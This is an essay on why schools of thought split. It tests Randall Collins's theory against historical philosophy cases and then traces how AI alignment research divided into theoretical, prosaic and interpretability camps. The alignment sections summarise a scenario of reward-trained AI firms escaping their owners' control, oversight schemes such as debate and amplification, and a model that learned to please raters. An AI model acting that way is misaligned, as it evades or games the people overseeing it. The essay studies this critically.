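One simulation limits how much each person can take in and removes positions that lose their followers. In *The Emergence of Cognitive Diversity in Idea Markets* (2009), the marketing scholar Paul Dwyer asked whether groups that form around shared tastes still contain varied ways of thinking. His model has a grid of 100 by 100 cells whose opposite edges join. Each cell is a theme, and neighbouring cells are similar themes. Each simulated person, or agent, prefers one theme and wanders the grid looking for a *kiosk*, a fixed position devoted to a theme close to their own.

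An agent has a limited attention span, set at random below 1,000 time steps. If it hasn't found a suitable kiosk when its attention runs out, it may start one at its preferred theme. Its chance of doing so equals its "charisma", a random number between 0 and 1, so this happens about half the time. A kiosk that attracts nobody who shares its theme turns back into an ordinary agent. Kiosks also pull passing agents towards them. Dwyer tried six versions of this pull, basing it on the number of followers, the benefit of collaborating with them or the closeness of the theme, each with and without the effect of charisma.

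Dwyer ran the model with populations from 1,000 to 10,000 agents, in steps of 1,000, for 5,000 time steps each. In every population, the number of kiosks rose and then levelled off. It settled at a lower level when agents went where collaboration would benefit them most. Dwyer interprets this as people giving up some of their own preferences to work together. He also compared the curve with the growth in the number of weblogs up to 2007, which was slowing in a similar way.

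The steady number of kiosks seems to keep rising as the population grows. Dwyer reports that the number of kiosks per agent "seems" to settle at a constant proportion in larger populations. At one kiosk per fifty agents, for instance, 5,000 agents would support 100 kiosks and 10,000 would support 200. Within each population, the number levels off over time, which is easy to mistake for a ceiling of the kind Collins describes. The grid must fill up eventually, but that would be a limit on the number of themes.

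The simulation therefore shows that limited personal attention is not enough to produce Collins's ceiling. Agents look for kiosks only within a radius of five to ten cells, or about 1 to 3 percent of the grid. Each can follow only a few positions, but agents in different places follow different ones, so a larger population can support more positions in total. Collins's ceiling also requires everybody in the field to follow the same few quarrels. A researcher could test this by measuring how much the reading of two randomly chosen members overlaps. If the overlap is small, the field probably contains several attention spaces, even if its members call it a single field.

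### How to run the test

A fair test needs its definitions settled before anybody counts. It could go as follows.

1. Fix the field. Name the departments, journals or meeting places whose members belong to it, and decide what would show that it had become two fields. Keep to this whatever the count turns out to be.
2. Fix the criterion for a school. Two groups could count as separate schools only if students have to choose between them, which also settles the level at which to count.
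3. Fix the dates. Divide the period into equal intervals, and end it at least a generation ago, so that enough time has passed to see which groups found successors.
4. For the start of each interval, record the number of schools, and the size, posts and income of each. Add who worked with whom, who taught whom, and where members stood on the open questions.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen these records list what happened to each school in the interval, whether it split, merged, died out or stayed as it was.

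The records in step 4 must come from before each split or merger because money and members move afterwards. A new branch may attract funds once it is well known, and a historian who looked only at the later accounts would conclude that money had caused the split. Periods without a split or merger matter too. Finding that most schools that split were large would mean little without knowing how many large schools did not split.

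The criteria in steps 1 and 2 will always be partly arbitrary, so the historian should repeat the count with stricter and looser versions. The choice of threshold may be why mergers outnumbered splits in the physics study but not in the computing one. A result that appears under only one definition of a school is weak evidence for any of the four explanations.

The test would also need many schools. Suppose a quarter of schools fail to find successors in an uncrowded field and half fail in a crowded one, as a ceiling might imply. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a historian would need about 58 schools from each kind of field. If an uncrowded field has five schools and a crowded one has eight, that means about twelve generations of uncrowded fields and seven or eight of crowded ones. The real number is probably higher,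 because this calculation assumes that each school's fate is independent of the others', while wars and university closings hit every school in a field at once.

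## What the history of philosophy shows

Collins didn't test his theory in this way. He drew it from charts of philosophers' networks and supports it with episodes from Germany, India, the ancient Mediterranean and modern Europe. Historians could still check whether support or doctrine changed first in each episode. If money and posts decide which schools split and which unite, a school's support should change before its doctrines do. If attention is limited, a school should also gain or lose followers when its rivals change, even if its own support stays the same.

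### The German Idealists

Collins counts Kant, Fichte, Schelling, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher and Hegel in the Idealist cluster. In his account, their picture of a world made of unfolding ideas, which express a spirit of freedom, suited professors who were claiming university posts on the strength of original research. University reform then gave them more slots to fill, and they divided, though the dates don't fit this order well.

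| Year | Doctrine | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1781 | Kant publishes the *Critique of Pure Reason*. | He is already a professor at Königsberg. |
| 1794 | Fichte publishes the first version of his own system. | He becomes a professor at Jena. |
| 1799 | Kant publicly rejects Fichte's system. | Fichte loses his chair after critics accuse him of atheism. |
| 1802 | Fichte and Schelling stop writing to each other. | Schelling teaches at Jena, and Fichte has no chair. |
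| 1807 | Hegel publishes the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, whose preface offends Schelling. | Hegel leaves Jena to edit a newspaper. |
| 1810 | The main Idealists have already parted. | The University of Berlin, the model for the reform, opens with Fichte among its professors. |
| 1818 | Hegel's system is becoming the leading one. | Hegel takes the Berlin chair that Fichte held until his death in 1814. |

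Hegel, who eventually had the most followers, broke with Schelling when he had no secure post, and then spent eight years as headmaster of a school in Nuremberg. Collins could reply that the reform began at Jena in the 1790s, where the Idealists first gathered. Jena did give Fichte and Schelling chairs, but it could support only a few philosophers, and Fichte soon lost his chair. The new posts better explain how doctrines that already differed became separate schools. At Berlin, Hegel could train pupils who went on to hold chairs, which he could not have done at Nuremberg.

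By the late 1790s, before their quarrels, the Idealists were already among the most discussed philosophers in Germany, which fits the claim that movements split once they have won an audience. The German case is therefore better evidence that schools split over attention than that they split over academic posts. But it fits the theory that schools are rival bets about equally well. In their surviving letters, Fichte and Schelling argue over whether nature needs a philosophy of its own or whether everything must follow from the self, and they disagreed about this well before they broke off contact.

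Even the line from Kant to Hegel was partly shaped by the philosophers who succeeded. The sociologist Fuller (2000), in *Social Epistemology*, follows Collins in arguing that Fichte, as an organiser, redefined the field so that Kant became the focus of later debate. Kant himself rejected Fichte, which suggests that he did not see himself as the founder of this school.

### Schopenhauer's two audiences

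Schopenhauer failed in Berlin despite good contacts. He had studied under Fichte, and Collins points out that he had sponsors in Goethe's circle at Weimar and Jena, where the Idealists had started. Hegel developed late and became well known only in the late 1810s. He took over Fichte's chair two years before Schopenhauer began lecturing, so on Collins's reading a slot had just been filled.

Schopenhauer's later success is better evidence than his earlier failure for treating attention and academic posts as separate causes, because his material support hardly changed. He lived on inherited money and never held a university chair. In 1851 he published a collection of essays that general readers could enjoy, and in 1853 an admiring article in a British review helped make him known in Germany. By then opinion had also turned against Hegel.

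But the case is weak evidence for a ceiling. To show that Schopenhauer had to wait for a free slot, somebody would have to count the positions that German readers were following in 1820 and again in the 1850s. His later fame also has simpler explanations, such as the new book or the disappointment after the failed revolutions of 1848, which may have made readers more receptive to a pessimist. His fame also did not produce a school in the strict sense. His most prominent followers were Richard Wagner, a composer, and Friedrich Nietzsche, who held a chair in classical philology, and neither trained philosophers to carry on Schopenhauer's system.

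### Buddhists and Hindus in India

Collins presents Dharmakirti's synthesis as a last effort by Buddhists whose monastic universities had lost their support, but none of the dates specialists propose for Dharmakirti fits this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011, revised 2026) gives the standard dates as about 600 to 660. Some recent scholars put his work in the middle of the sixth century, or his life between 550 and 610. Tibetan sources connect him with Nalanda, the greatest of the monastic universities. It lasted until about 1200, more than five centuries, or some sixteen of Collins's generations, after his death.

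Buddhist institutions also gained new support after him. The Pala kings of eastern India founded several large monasteries in the eighth and ninth centuries, including Vikramashila, which became Nalanda's chief rival. The best evidence for Collins's view comes from the Chinese monk Xuanzang, who studied at Nalanda in the 630s and found it flourishing, but reported deserted monasteries in many other parts of India. Theosophy Trust's *Dharmakirti* describes Nalanda as increasingly isolated during its last four centuries, though it places Dharmakirti in the eighth century, later than specialists do. Buddhism may well have been declining in India as a whole while its leading philosophers were secure.

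Dharmakirti did reconcile rival Buddhist doctrines in one respect, by presenting most of his philosophy so that both idealists and Buddhists who believed in objects outside the mind could accept it. Yet much of his philosophy was new, and he aimed it at opponents outside Buddhism as well as at earlier Buddhist commentators. He argued, for example, that a thing is real only if it has effects. Each blue object affects other things, but the general property of blueness has no effects, so it must be a fiction that people need for thought and language. This contradicted the Hindu Nyaya school, which held that such properties exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Dharmakirti's school with provoking the most important debates between Buddhists and their rivals.

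A last defence should also have few successors. Recognition of Dharmakirti's work was slow, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his approach set the tone for most later Buddhist philosophy in India. The book *Brains, Buddhas, and Believing* calls the tradition that began with him arguably the dominant one. The eighth-century monk Shantarakshita fits Collins's rule better, because he combined the two main Mahayana Buddhist philosophies with Dharmakirti's logic. But he had a new patron, the king of Tibet, and helped found the first monastery there. Indian Buddhism therefore gives little support to the rule that declining schools unite.

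The Hindu half of the case is stronger. The Vedanta philosophers all claimed to interpret the same scriptures, but they divided over how the soul is related to God. Shankara taught in about the eighth century that the two are ultimately identical. Around 1100 Ramanuja said that souls are real parts of God, and in the thirteenth century Madhva held that they are eternally distinct. These were full splits, since each position acquired its own monasteries and teachers, which it still has. They happened as patronage was moving towards Hindu institutions. But Ramanuja's school formed while Buddhists were still teaching at Nalanda, so it didn't need Buddhism to disappear first. The Hindu splits are therefore evidence that support helps schools to split, but they don't settle whether there is a limit on the number of schools.

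### Greek schools and two syntheses

Greek philosophy in the century after Socrates is the best evidence for the law of small numbers. Socrates' pupils founded several schools, including Plato's Academy and others at Megara, Cyrene and Elis, and around 300 BC Epicurus and the Stoics added two more. Most of the smaller schools were gone within a few generations. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books cites Anchipylus, Moschus and Plistenos, three members of the school of Elis, as names hardly anybody has heard of. As Collins predicts, the number of schools rose and the surplus then failed to recruit.

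The survivors also had advantages unrelated to the number of schools. They were based in Athens, where students came from all over the Greek world, while Elis and Cyrene were far away. Epicurus and Aristotle's successor Theophrastus left land to their followers in their wills. The Stoics lasted as long as the rest, which is harder to explain by property because they met in a public colonnade, from which they took their name. The Greek evidence fits a limit on attention, but two or three extinct schools are too few to separate the effect of that limit from the effects of money and location.

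For about two centuries afterwards, the four schools neither split lastingly nor merged, which is mainly evidence for the role of material support. Then the Roman general Sulla besieged Athens in 86 BC, and his army damaged the grounds of the Academy and the Lyceum, Aristotle's school. Antiochus of Ascalon, who taught in Athens after the siege, argued that the Platonists, Aristotelians and Stoics had agreed on everything essential. This is close to the order that Collins's rule requires, in which schools lose support and then merge, though Antiochus may have reached his view before the siege. Nearly three centuries later, the emperor Marcus Aurelius paid for chairs in Athens for all four schools, so by then their number depended partly on imperial funding.

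Plotinus taught in Rome from about 244 until shortly before his death in 270. His pupil Porphyry noticed that his writings contained Stoic and Aristotelian doctrines beneath their Platonism. Collins links this synthesis to growing political support for Christianity, but that support came later. The emperor Decius persecuted Christians in 250, and Constantine didn't begin to favour them until about 312. The pagan schools could still have been short of support, because civil war and inflation were ruining the cities that paid for teachers. If so, the rule holds with a different cause. The later history also fits the rule. Pagan philosophers after Plotinus were nearly all Platonists who taught Aristotle as an introduction to Plato, which amounts to a merger, and the Epicureans, whose doctrine Plotinus rejected, died out.

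The other European synthesis, by Suárez, doesn't fit. He published his main work in 1597, when Descartes was a year old, so he cannot have been defending the scholastics against Descartes. His order, the Jesuits, was young and was opening colleges all over Catholic Europe. According to Fuller, Collins himself describes late sixteenth-century Spain as Europe's first "knowledge society", with 32 universities and 3 percent of its men attending them, a share the United States did not match until the early twentieth century. Suárez may have been answering humanists and Protestants, who had attacked the scholastics for decades, but he still combined two old doctrines from inside a growing institution. Meanwhile, Spain's Jesuits and Dominicans were fighting bitterly over free will and divine grace, which does look like well-supported scholars dividing.

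### The early twentieth century

In Collins's most recent case, the Neo-Kantians, Idealists, evolutionists and vitalists gave way to the phenomenologists, logical positivists and ordinary-language philosophers. The Neo-Kantians had returned to Kant for a theory of scientific knowledge, and the vitalists thought that explaining life required a principle beyond physics and chemistry. The ordinary-language philosophers traced many philosophical problems to the misuse of everyday words.

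The Neo-Kantians lost ground although they were not obviously weak, having held many of the philosophy chairs in Germany before the First World War. Collins says that well-supported schools can survive any amount of criticism, yet this one lost recruits as able as Heidegger and Carnap, who both came from the network of the Neo-Kantian Rickert. Collins also traces phenomenology and the Vienna Circle, the group of logical positivists to which Carnap belonged, back to late nineteenth-century disputes over the foundations of mathematics. Those disputes produced modern logic, a new tool that promised results Neo-Kantian methods did not. The episode does not show weak schools uniting, and it supports the view of schools as rival bets at least as well.

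Academic posts mattered too, but mostly after the debate had already shifted. From 1933 the Nazi government drove Jewish and left-wing professors out of the universities. Ernst Cassirer, the most eminent Neo-Kantian still teaching, left Germany that year, and most of the Vienna Circle eventually emigrated. The dismissals help explain why Neo-Kantianism had no chance to recover and why logical positivism later flourished in the United States.

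It is also doubtful whether the three new schools shared one attention space. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books writes that phenomenology was hardly visible in Britain, and that logical positivism at its height had exactly two adherents in France. Carnap and Heidegger did share an audience, since both wrote in German, and in 1932 Carnap used Heidegger's sentences about "the Nothing" as examples of nonsense. But ordinary-language philosophy flourished mainly at Oxford after 1945. The count of three covers several countries and about forty years, and perhaps no audience ever followed all three schools at once.

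### Counting pages

The cases illustrate the theory, but the law of small numbers rests on Collins's charts, which use page counts to rank 136 figures as major, 366 as secondary and 2,152 as minor. He relied on sources such as the detailed Cambridge histories rather than short popular ones. The reviewer praises these sources and finds little fault with his lists of who taught or argued with whom.

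The first total, 136, is too small for every generation to have had two major thinkers, which is the claim the reviewer attributes to Collins. It would cover only 68 generations, and China alone had more than 70 between Confucius and 1900. The rule can therefore apply only to generations that Collins classes as creative. The page counts also help to decide which generations those are, so the rule is partly circular.

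Hindsight is a bigger problem, because historians who are short of space may fold minor schools into major ones. Long histories leave more room, and the thousands of minor names in Collins's charts include members of many schools that failed. But the charts can only include people whose names were recorded. *The Sociology of Philosophies* has a three-page appendix on the gaps in the record.

Page counts also measure attention from later generations, while the theory is about attention at the time. The two can be centuries apart. Spinoza came to be seen as one of the great philosophers about a hundred years after his death, and Aristotle was overshadowed by Plato until medieval scholars revived him. A modern history gives Schopenhauer a long chapter among the philosophers of 1820, when almost nobody came to hear him. Using page counts to estimate how many positions Berlin's students were following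 that year would therefore credit Schopenhauer with a slot that, on Collins's own account, he never had.

### The critics and Collins's answers

*In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy* (Fuller 2000) finds that the histories also narrow what counts as philosophy. They tend to treat it as something philosophers do for other philosophers, centred on logic, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, so Machiavelli hardly appears in Collins's book. Fuller adds that these histories all date from the twentieth century, when philosophers were disputing where their discipline ended. In his view, Collins reflects the profession's picture of itself when he should be looking beneath it. If whole traditions of political and legal thought are missing, the number of schools will look smaller than it was. Collins could defend the omission as a way of setting the field's boundary, but that boundary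 would then be the one drawn by the philosophers who prevailed.

Fuller would also look outside the field for the causes of division, suggesting that many philosophical positions began as arguments in public disputes. In his account, rationalism offered a way to prevent religious quarrels that nobody could settle, and empiricism offered a way to secure minimal agreement despite them. This would explain where schools divide without appealing to competition for slots. But Fuller gives only a few examples, and they come in opposing pairs, such as realism and instrumentalism in the philosophy of science. Whatever caused the divisions, these pairs fit Collins's claim that ideas develop through opposition.

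Other critics object to treating philosophers as competitors for attention. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books compares Collins's book to a learned work on opera by a man born deaf. Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore attacked the Idealists because they thought them wrong, and a theory that treats positions as tokens in a game can't explain why some ideas attract people and others don't. Goodman (2001), in *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory*, values Collins's account of conflict within a field but finds his account of individual encounters more problematic. In *The Curious Historical Determinism of Randall Collins* (2003), a sociologist and a philosopher question his search for universal patterns and prefer to interpret intellectual change rather than explain it by general laws.

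In his review of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Bober doubts some of Collins's rankings. Herbert Spencer, who was popular in his day but soon forgotten, is ranked as a major figure. Bernard Bolzano in Prague and Giambattista Vico in Naples, who both worked far from the main networks, are ranked as only secondary. If historians give fewer pages to thinkers without pupils, the ranking method partly produces the finding that great philosophers are well connected. Bober also complains that Collins relies on secondary sources and passes over most women. He likens Collins's law to the theory that unequal rewards put the ablest people in the most important positions. That comparison is unfair, since Collins thinks the losers' ideas were often just as good.

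Collins responds to the objection about motives in the 2002 article. He grants that rivals are sincere, and argues that the ideal of truth grew out of contests between schools, such as those in Plato's Athens, and that even sceptics want others to take them seriously. His response doesn't explain why one sincere argument wins more followers than another.

His answer on hindsight is more radical. In the 1998 book he measures creativity by how far ideas travel across generations, and he sees no sense in imagining deserving thinkers whom history overlooked. That is a reasonable definition of influence, and it protects his rankings from the charge of unfairness. But it doesn't support his ceiling on the number of schools, which depends on how many positions people could follow while the schools were active.

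Old histories of philosophy could help settle that question. Historians in the 1840s and the 1990s wrote about the same German philosophers, but the later ones had 150 more years of hindsight. If the older books describe ten or twelve rival positions and the newer ones describe five, the number is small largely because the other positions were forgotten. If both describe about five, the case for a limit on attention is much stronger.

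## How prosaic, theoretical and interpretability work parted

AI alignment is in one way a better test case than German Idealism, because its researchers published most of their reasons at the time. The dates of their papers and posts show whether a change of view came before or after a change of collaborators, employer or funding. In the early 2010s most alignment researchers were theorists, many working at or with MIRI. Ten years later the field had three camps, two of which had drawn most of their early members from machine learning rather than from the theorists.

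### Christiano's move away from theory

Paul Christiano, who gave prosaic alignment its name, began as a theorist. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) reports that Christiano was active from 2010 on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place, and was doing significant alignment research by 2013. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now works on agent foundations. In his history of the field, he also attacks much of it, including his own past.

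A 2013 paper that Christiano wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and two others gives an idea of the work he left. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The paper replaces truth with probability, and shows that a system can know its own probabilities almost exactly. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

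if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Whenever the probability that the system gives a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. The system therefore knows its own probabilities almost exactly, but not quite, and the difference matters for sentences about themselves. Let φ be "The system gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". If the system gave φ less than 1/2, it would be certain that φ is true and would have to give it a probability of 1. If it gave φ more than 1/2, it would be certain that φ is false and would have to give it 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and the system can't tell whether it is slightly below or slightly above. A result like this appeals to theorists because it holds however the machine is built, but for the same reason it offers no direct guidance on training a neural network.

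By 2015 Christiano was writing about machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016), who set out a MIRI agenda for aligning machine-learning systems, cite a piece of his from that year. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI, where he eventually led the team working on aligning language models, and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. His change of direction therefore came before he joined OpenAI.

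### The two groups he argued against

In a November 2016 post, Christiano explained why he thought ordinary machine learning was dangerous enough to work on. He expected developers to train powerful systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. He imagined a company run entirely by such a program, with profit as its reward. The shareholders would benefit while they controlled the program's hardware and its reward. Profit is easy to calculate, but nobody knew how to write down a reward for doing what people want. If such companies outgrew their owners and the courts, people would be unable to control them. An agreement to use only weaker, controllable systems would be unstable, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

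One group he answered thought that useful work had to wait until people knew more about what powerful AI would look like. He replied that waiting could help only so much. Suppose three designs are possible, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and each needs completely different alignment work. Researchers who work only on the first design have a 50 percent chance that their work will apply, so knowing the right design in advance would at most double its value. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the chance of the likeliest design. He thought that only large-scale choices of architecture could matter that much, and that there were few of those. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as it would if powerful AI arrived later.

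The other group, mostly at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a system built this way, and that safe AI needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that showing a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no argument he knew came close. If the problem turned out to be impossible, a convincing demonstration would be valuable, because it might persuade AI developers to take another route or to coordinate.

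Both replies are about where an extra researcher does most good, much like the reasoning of Kitcher's chemists. They don't show that prosaic alignment will work, and they would hold even for someone who thought the theorists were probably right. But Christiano also said that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, and that claim does depend on judgements the theorists rejected.

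Some of those judgements concerned AI in general. He thought that any single problem was unlikely to reduce the future's value by 10 percent, and that things that went wrong at one stage might go right at another. According to AI Impacts, MIRI defined success as guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as the people who built them. In 2018 he also argued, against Yudkowsky, that AI would improve gradually rather than in a sudden leap. This matters for method because researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems if progress is gradual, but would have only theory to rely on if it came in a sudden leap.

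Ngo thinks Christiano was wrong to set prosaic alignment against understanding intelligence, because how people will build powerful AI is a separate question from what they need to know to align it. AI built with ordinary machine learning could still need a theory of agents to make it safe, and Ngo now works on that combination. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion, since it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods. Someone who uses agent theory to align neural networks does the first but not the second. Some of the distance between the camps may therefore come from a term with two overlapping meanings, as in Kuhn's example of the word "planet".

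### New colleagues, and money for both sides

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, had six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. None listed MIRI as an affiliation. The prosaic camp therefore grew mainly from people who already worked on machine learning, and Christiano joined them without bringing many theorists with him.

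MIRI was moving in the same direction. It started its own machine-learning project in 2016, and *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk from that year, begins from the idea that future general AI may share many qualities with present-day systems. The agenda by Taylor et al. covers eight research areas. It requires solutions to work for systems far more capable than today's, and rejects any that depend on the system never discovering some fact. So in 2016 the two sides worked on overlapping subjects and read each other's work. They drifted further apart when Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, left MIRI in 2017, and MIRI soon began keeping much of its research private for fear of speeding up AI. Outsiders can't cite or argue with unpublished work, so the theorists also lost attention.

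Funding grew quickly in these years, and much faster for the newcomers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the field's largest funder, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. That year it also gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. Although MIRI's grant had grown more than sevenfold, it was less than a tenth of the year's total.

Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy judged researchers by conventional prestige, and so made the theorists a small part of a field they had founded. Personal ties may also have mattered. The foundation disclosed that Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. The grants to OpenAI explain why Christiano's kind of work attracted so many more people than MIRI's, but not why he changed his mind, since he had begun writing about machine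 learning two years before they were made.

### Three proposals for supervising what people can't check

Ordinary training that rewards whatever people approve of works only while people can tell good work from bad. Around 2018, researchers proposed three ways to extend human judgement to harder tasks: iterated amplification (Christiano), debate (Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI) and recursive reward modelling (Jan Leike at DeepMind). Ngo suspects that they amount to the same idea. The example of a person who must check a sum of 1,024 numbers but can do only one addition at a time shows how closely they are related.

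In amplification, the person gives each half of the list to a copy of an AI assistant, which splits its own list between two other copies, and so on until every copy has a single addition to do. Together they do 1,023 additions and return a total. Researchers then train a new assistant to give the team's answer directly. Copies of the new assistant form the next team, which can answer harder questions.

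In debate, one AI system states a total and a second disputes it. The first must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the person checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too, so the opponent picks that half and the first system divides it again. After ten rounds one number is left, and the person looks it up in the list. The person does 10 additions, compared with the amplified team's 1,023, because the opponent finds the faulty half in each round. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the judge could settle only NP questions, whose answers come with a short proof that is quick to check.

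In recursive reward modelling, people rate an AI system's attempts at easy tasks, and researchers train a second model to predict the ratings. That model supplies the reward for training the first system, which then helps people rate attempts at harder tasks. A system that people trust to add two numbers could help them check sums of four numbers, and then of eight.

Yudkowsky argued that reliable parts may not make a reliable whole, because a system trained to do something mostly does it but sometimes deviates in odd ways. If each of the 1,023 additions is right 99.9 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the total is right only about 36 percent of the time. Debate copes better because the opponent searches for the mistake, provided that it doesn't have the same blind spot. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a slightly weaker system, already well trained, would supervise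 each new one. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part in how the parts interact. He thinks debate is the only one of the three with substantial theoretical results, though none has struck him as a major insight.

The proposals competed, but they never had separate followings. Christiano was a co-author of the debate paper. Irving later moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and in 2021 Leike moved the other way. All three also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each used it in 2022 to produce a chat or instruction-following model.

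Anthropic began when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over how a company should develop AI safely. Like a split in a school of thought, their departure created a rival employer with its own recruits. But Anthropic's alignment methods were so close to OpenAI's that a researcher could move between the companies and stay in the same school.

### Interpretability came from machine learning

Interpretability, the third camp, began in computer vision, outside both agent foundations and prosaic alignment. By 2013 computer-vision researchers were making pictures of what the parts of a neural network respond to, to learn why networks worked so well. Chris Olah took up the subject at Google, where in 2015 he and two colleagues published the technique that became DeepDream. Later, at OpenAI, his team argued that researchers could trace how a network's units combine into *circuits*. In one network,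 for example, a unit that responded to cars drew on others that responded to wheels and windows. Olah then co-founded Anthropic and led its interpretability team.

Olah also had early ties to alignment, as joint lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But interpretability is not among the paper's five problems, which suggests that even he had not yet made it a branch of alignment research. If interpretability researchers broke with anyone, it was with others in machine learning, who, as Ngo recalls, were strongly attached to treating networks as black boxes. This history relies heavily on one founder's career. But later recruits, including Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, often came to interpretability because they were already worried about AI.

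One theorist changed his approach and joined machine-learning researchers who were becoming interested in safety, and a second group from machine learning arrived with its own subject, interpretability. The usual story that one field broke into three is therefore misleading. Interpretability is closer to Collins's cases of outsiders entering a field than to a strong school dividing to fill free slots. When outsiders enter a full attention space, they should push out or absorb a local school. Neither older camp disappeared when interpretability arrived, although the theorists' share of people and money kept falling. But a rise from two camps to three is within Collins's range, so it is not evidence against a ceiling of about six.

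### A division within interpretability

Interpretability researchers later had a dispute of their own. Sparse coding was their best-known method, but in March 2025 Nanda's team reported that it was worse at recognising harmful user requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool. A linear probe is a formula that researchers fit to a network's activations to detect one property.

In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now preferred to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on a concrete task, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. A few days later Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original ambition. He thinks a real explanation of a network should hold in situations nobody has tested, whereas a tool tuned to one task may fail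 in them. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding by how small a circuit they can find that still reproduces the network's behaviour. His group had recently trained networks in which most connections are zero, so that the remaining circuits are small enough to read.

The dispute continued in 2026. In a comment on Ngo's post, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote that practical uses are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones, and that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy. Ngo replied that he admires Olah's early work on circuits but has never praised sparse coding or the average interpretability paper. Both men can therefore accept that much of the field's output is weak but draw opposite lessons from it.

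Nobody in this dispute has yet left a school in the sense used here. Nanda's team gave up its own earlier programme, and Gao's group kept to a similar one at a different company. The dispute would become a split if students had to choose between the two approaches and then stayed with their choice. It fits well with Abbott's account of fields dividing again along an old line. In 2016 the theorists wanted a deep understanding of intelligence before anyone built it, while the prosaic researchers wanted to start with the systems they had. In 2025 interpretability researchers were disagreeing about whether to understand networks fully or to use whatever already helps.

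### Ngo's charge and the replies

Ngo explains the same history differently. In his account, prosaic alignment turned into "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument that building AI or working with AI companies would make it safer. His main example is OpenAI. He says Christiano's reputation for careful thought made the company's strategy look sounder, and he can't find any public criticism of it from Christiano's time there. Alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the web, partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. It was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a team member described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

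Ngo thinks that ambition and a wish to be close to power distorted people's reasoning, and says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His chief evidence is how flexible the arguments were. One concerned *overhangs*, resources that lie unused until somebody suddenly exploits them. Christiano argued that it would be better if powerful AI arrived when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because there would be less room for a sudden jump in spending. By this reasoning, faster progress now would slow progress later. Ngo objects that safety researchers found a similar reason to speed up nearly every ingredient of AI.

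A commenter replied that this misreads the argument, which is about the pace of progress at a given level of ability, not at a given date. If dangerous abilities arrive sooner, the argument goes, they will have less hardware to use, so the dangerous stage will last longer and leave more time for alignment work. The commenter granted that early successes might also attract enough investment in hardware to cancel the effect. The core of this dispute is factual, so it can be hard to settle, but settling it doesn't require guessing what another person is thinking.

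Christiano and Ngo also disagree about ChatGPT. Christiano thinks it would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of conversation, without human feedback. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Ngo conceded that accounting for this could shrink the difference considerably.

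Marks found Christiano's choices reasonable and said he would have made them himself. He argued that researchers need to study a simple method first, because otherwise they can't tell whether debate's success comes from the debate or from the human ratings it also uses. He accepted that he would need to rethink his career if work like Christiano's had made things worse overall, but he didn't think Ngo had shown this. Another commenter thought Ngo overestimated the role of motivated reasoning, since people who disagree on factual questions, such as how much alignment research AI will be able to do, will honestly choose different work. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team agreed with much of the criticism but didn't think it described his own reasoning. He had argued at the time that WebGPT was a poor way to help with alignment.

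Jan Kulveit, who works in an alignment group in Prague, raised a problem that bears directly on Collins's work. In early 2023 his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts, and chose not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and find money until its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit calls attention a currency. Daniel Kokotajlo became well known for his integrity because he joined OpenAI, left, and warned the public about it. Someone who had refused to join would have found it hard to get noticed. If Kulveit is right, working at the companies gives people a salary and also makes the field more likely to hear their criticisms.

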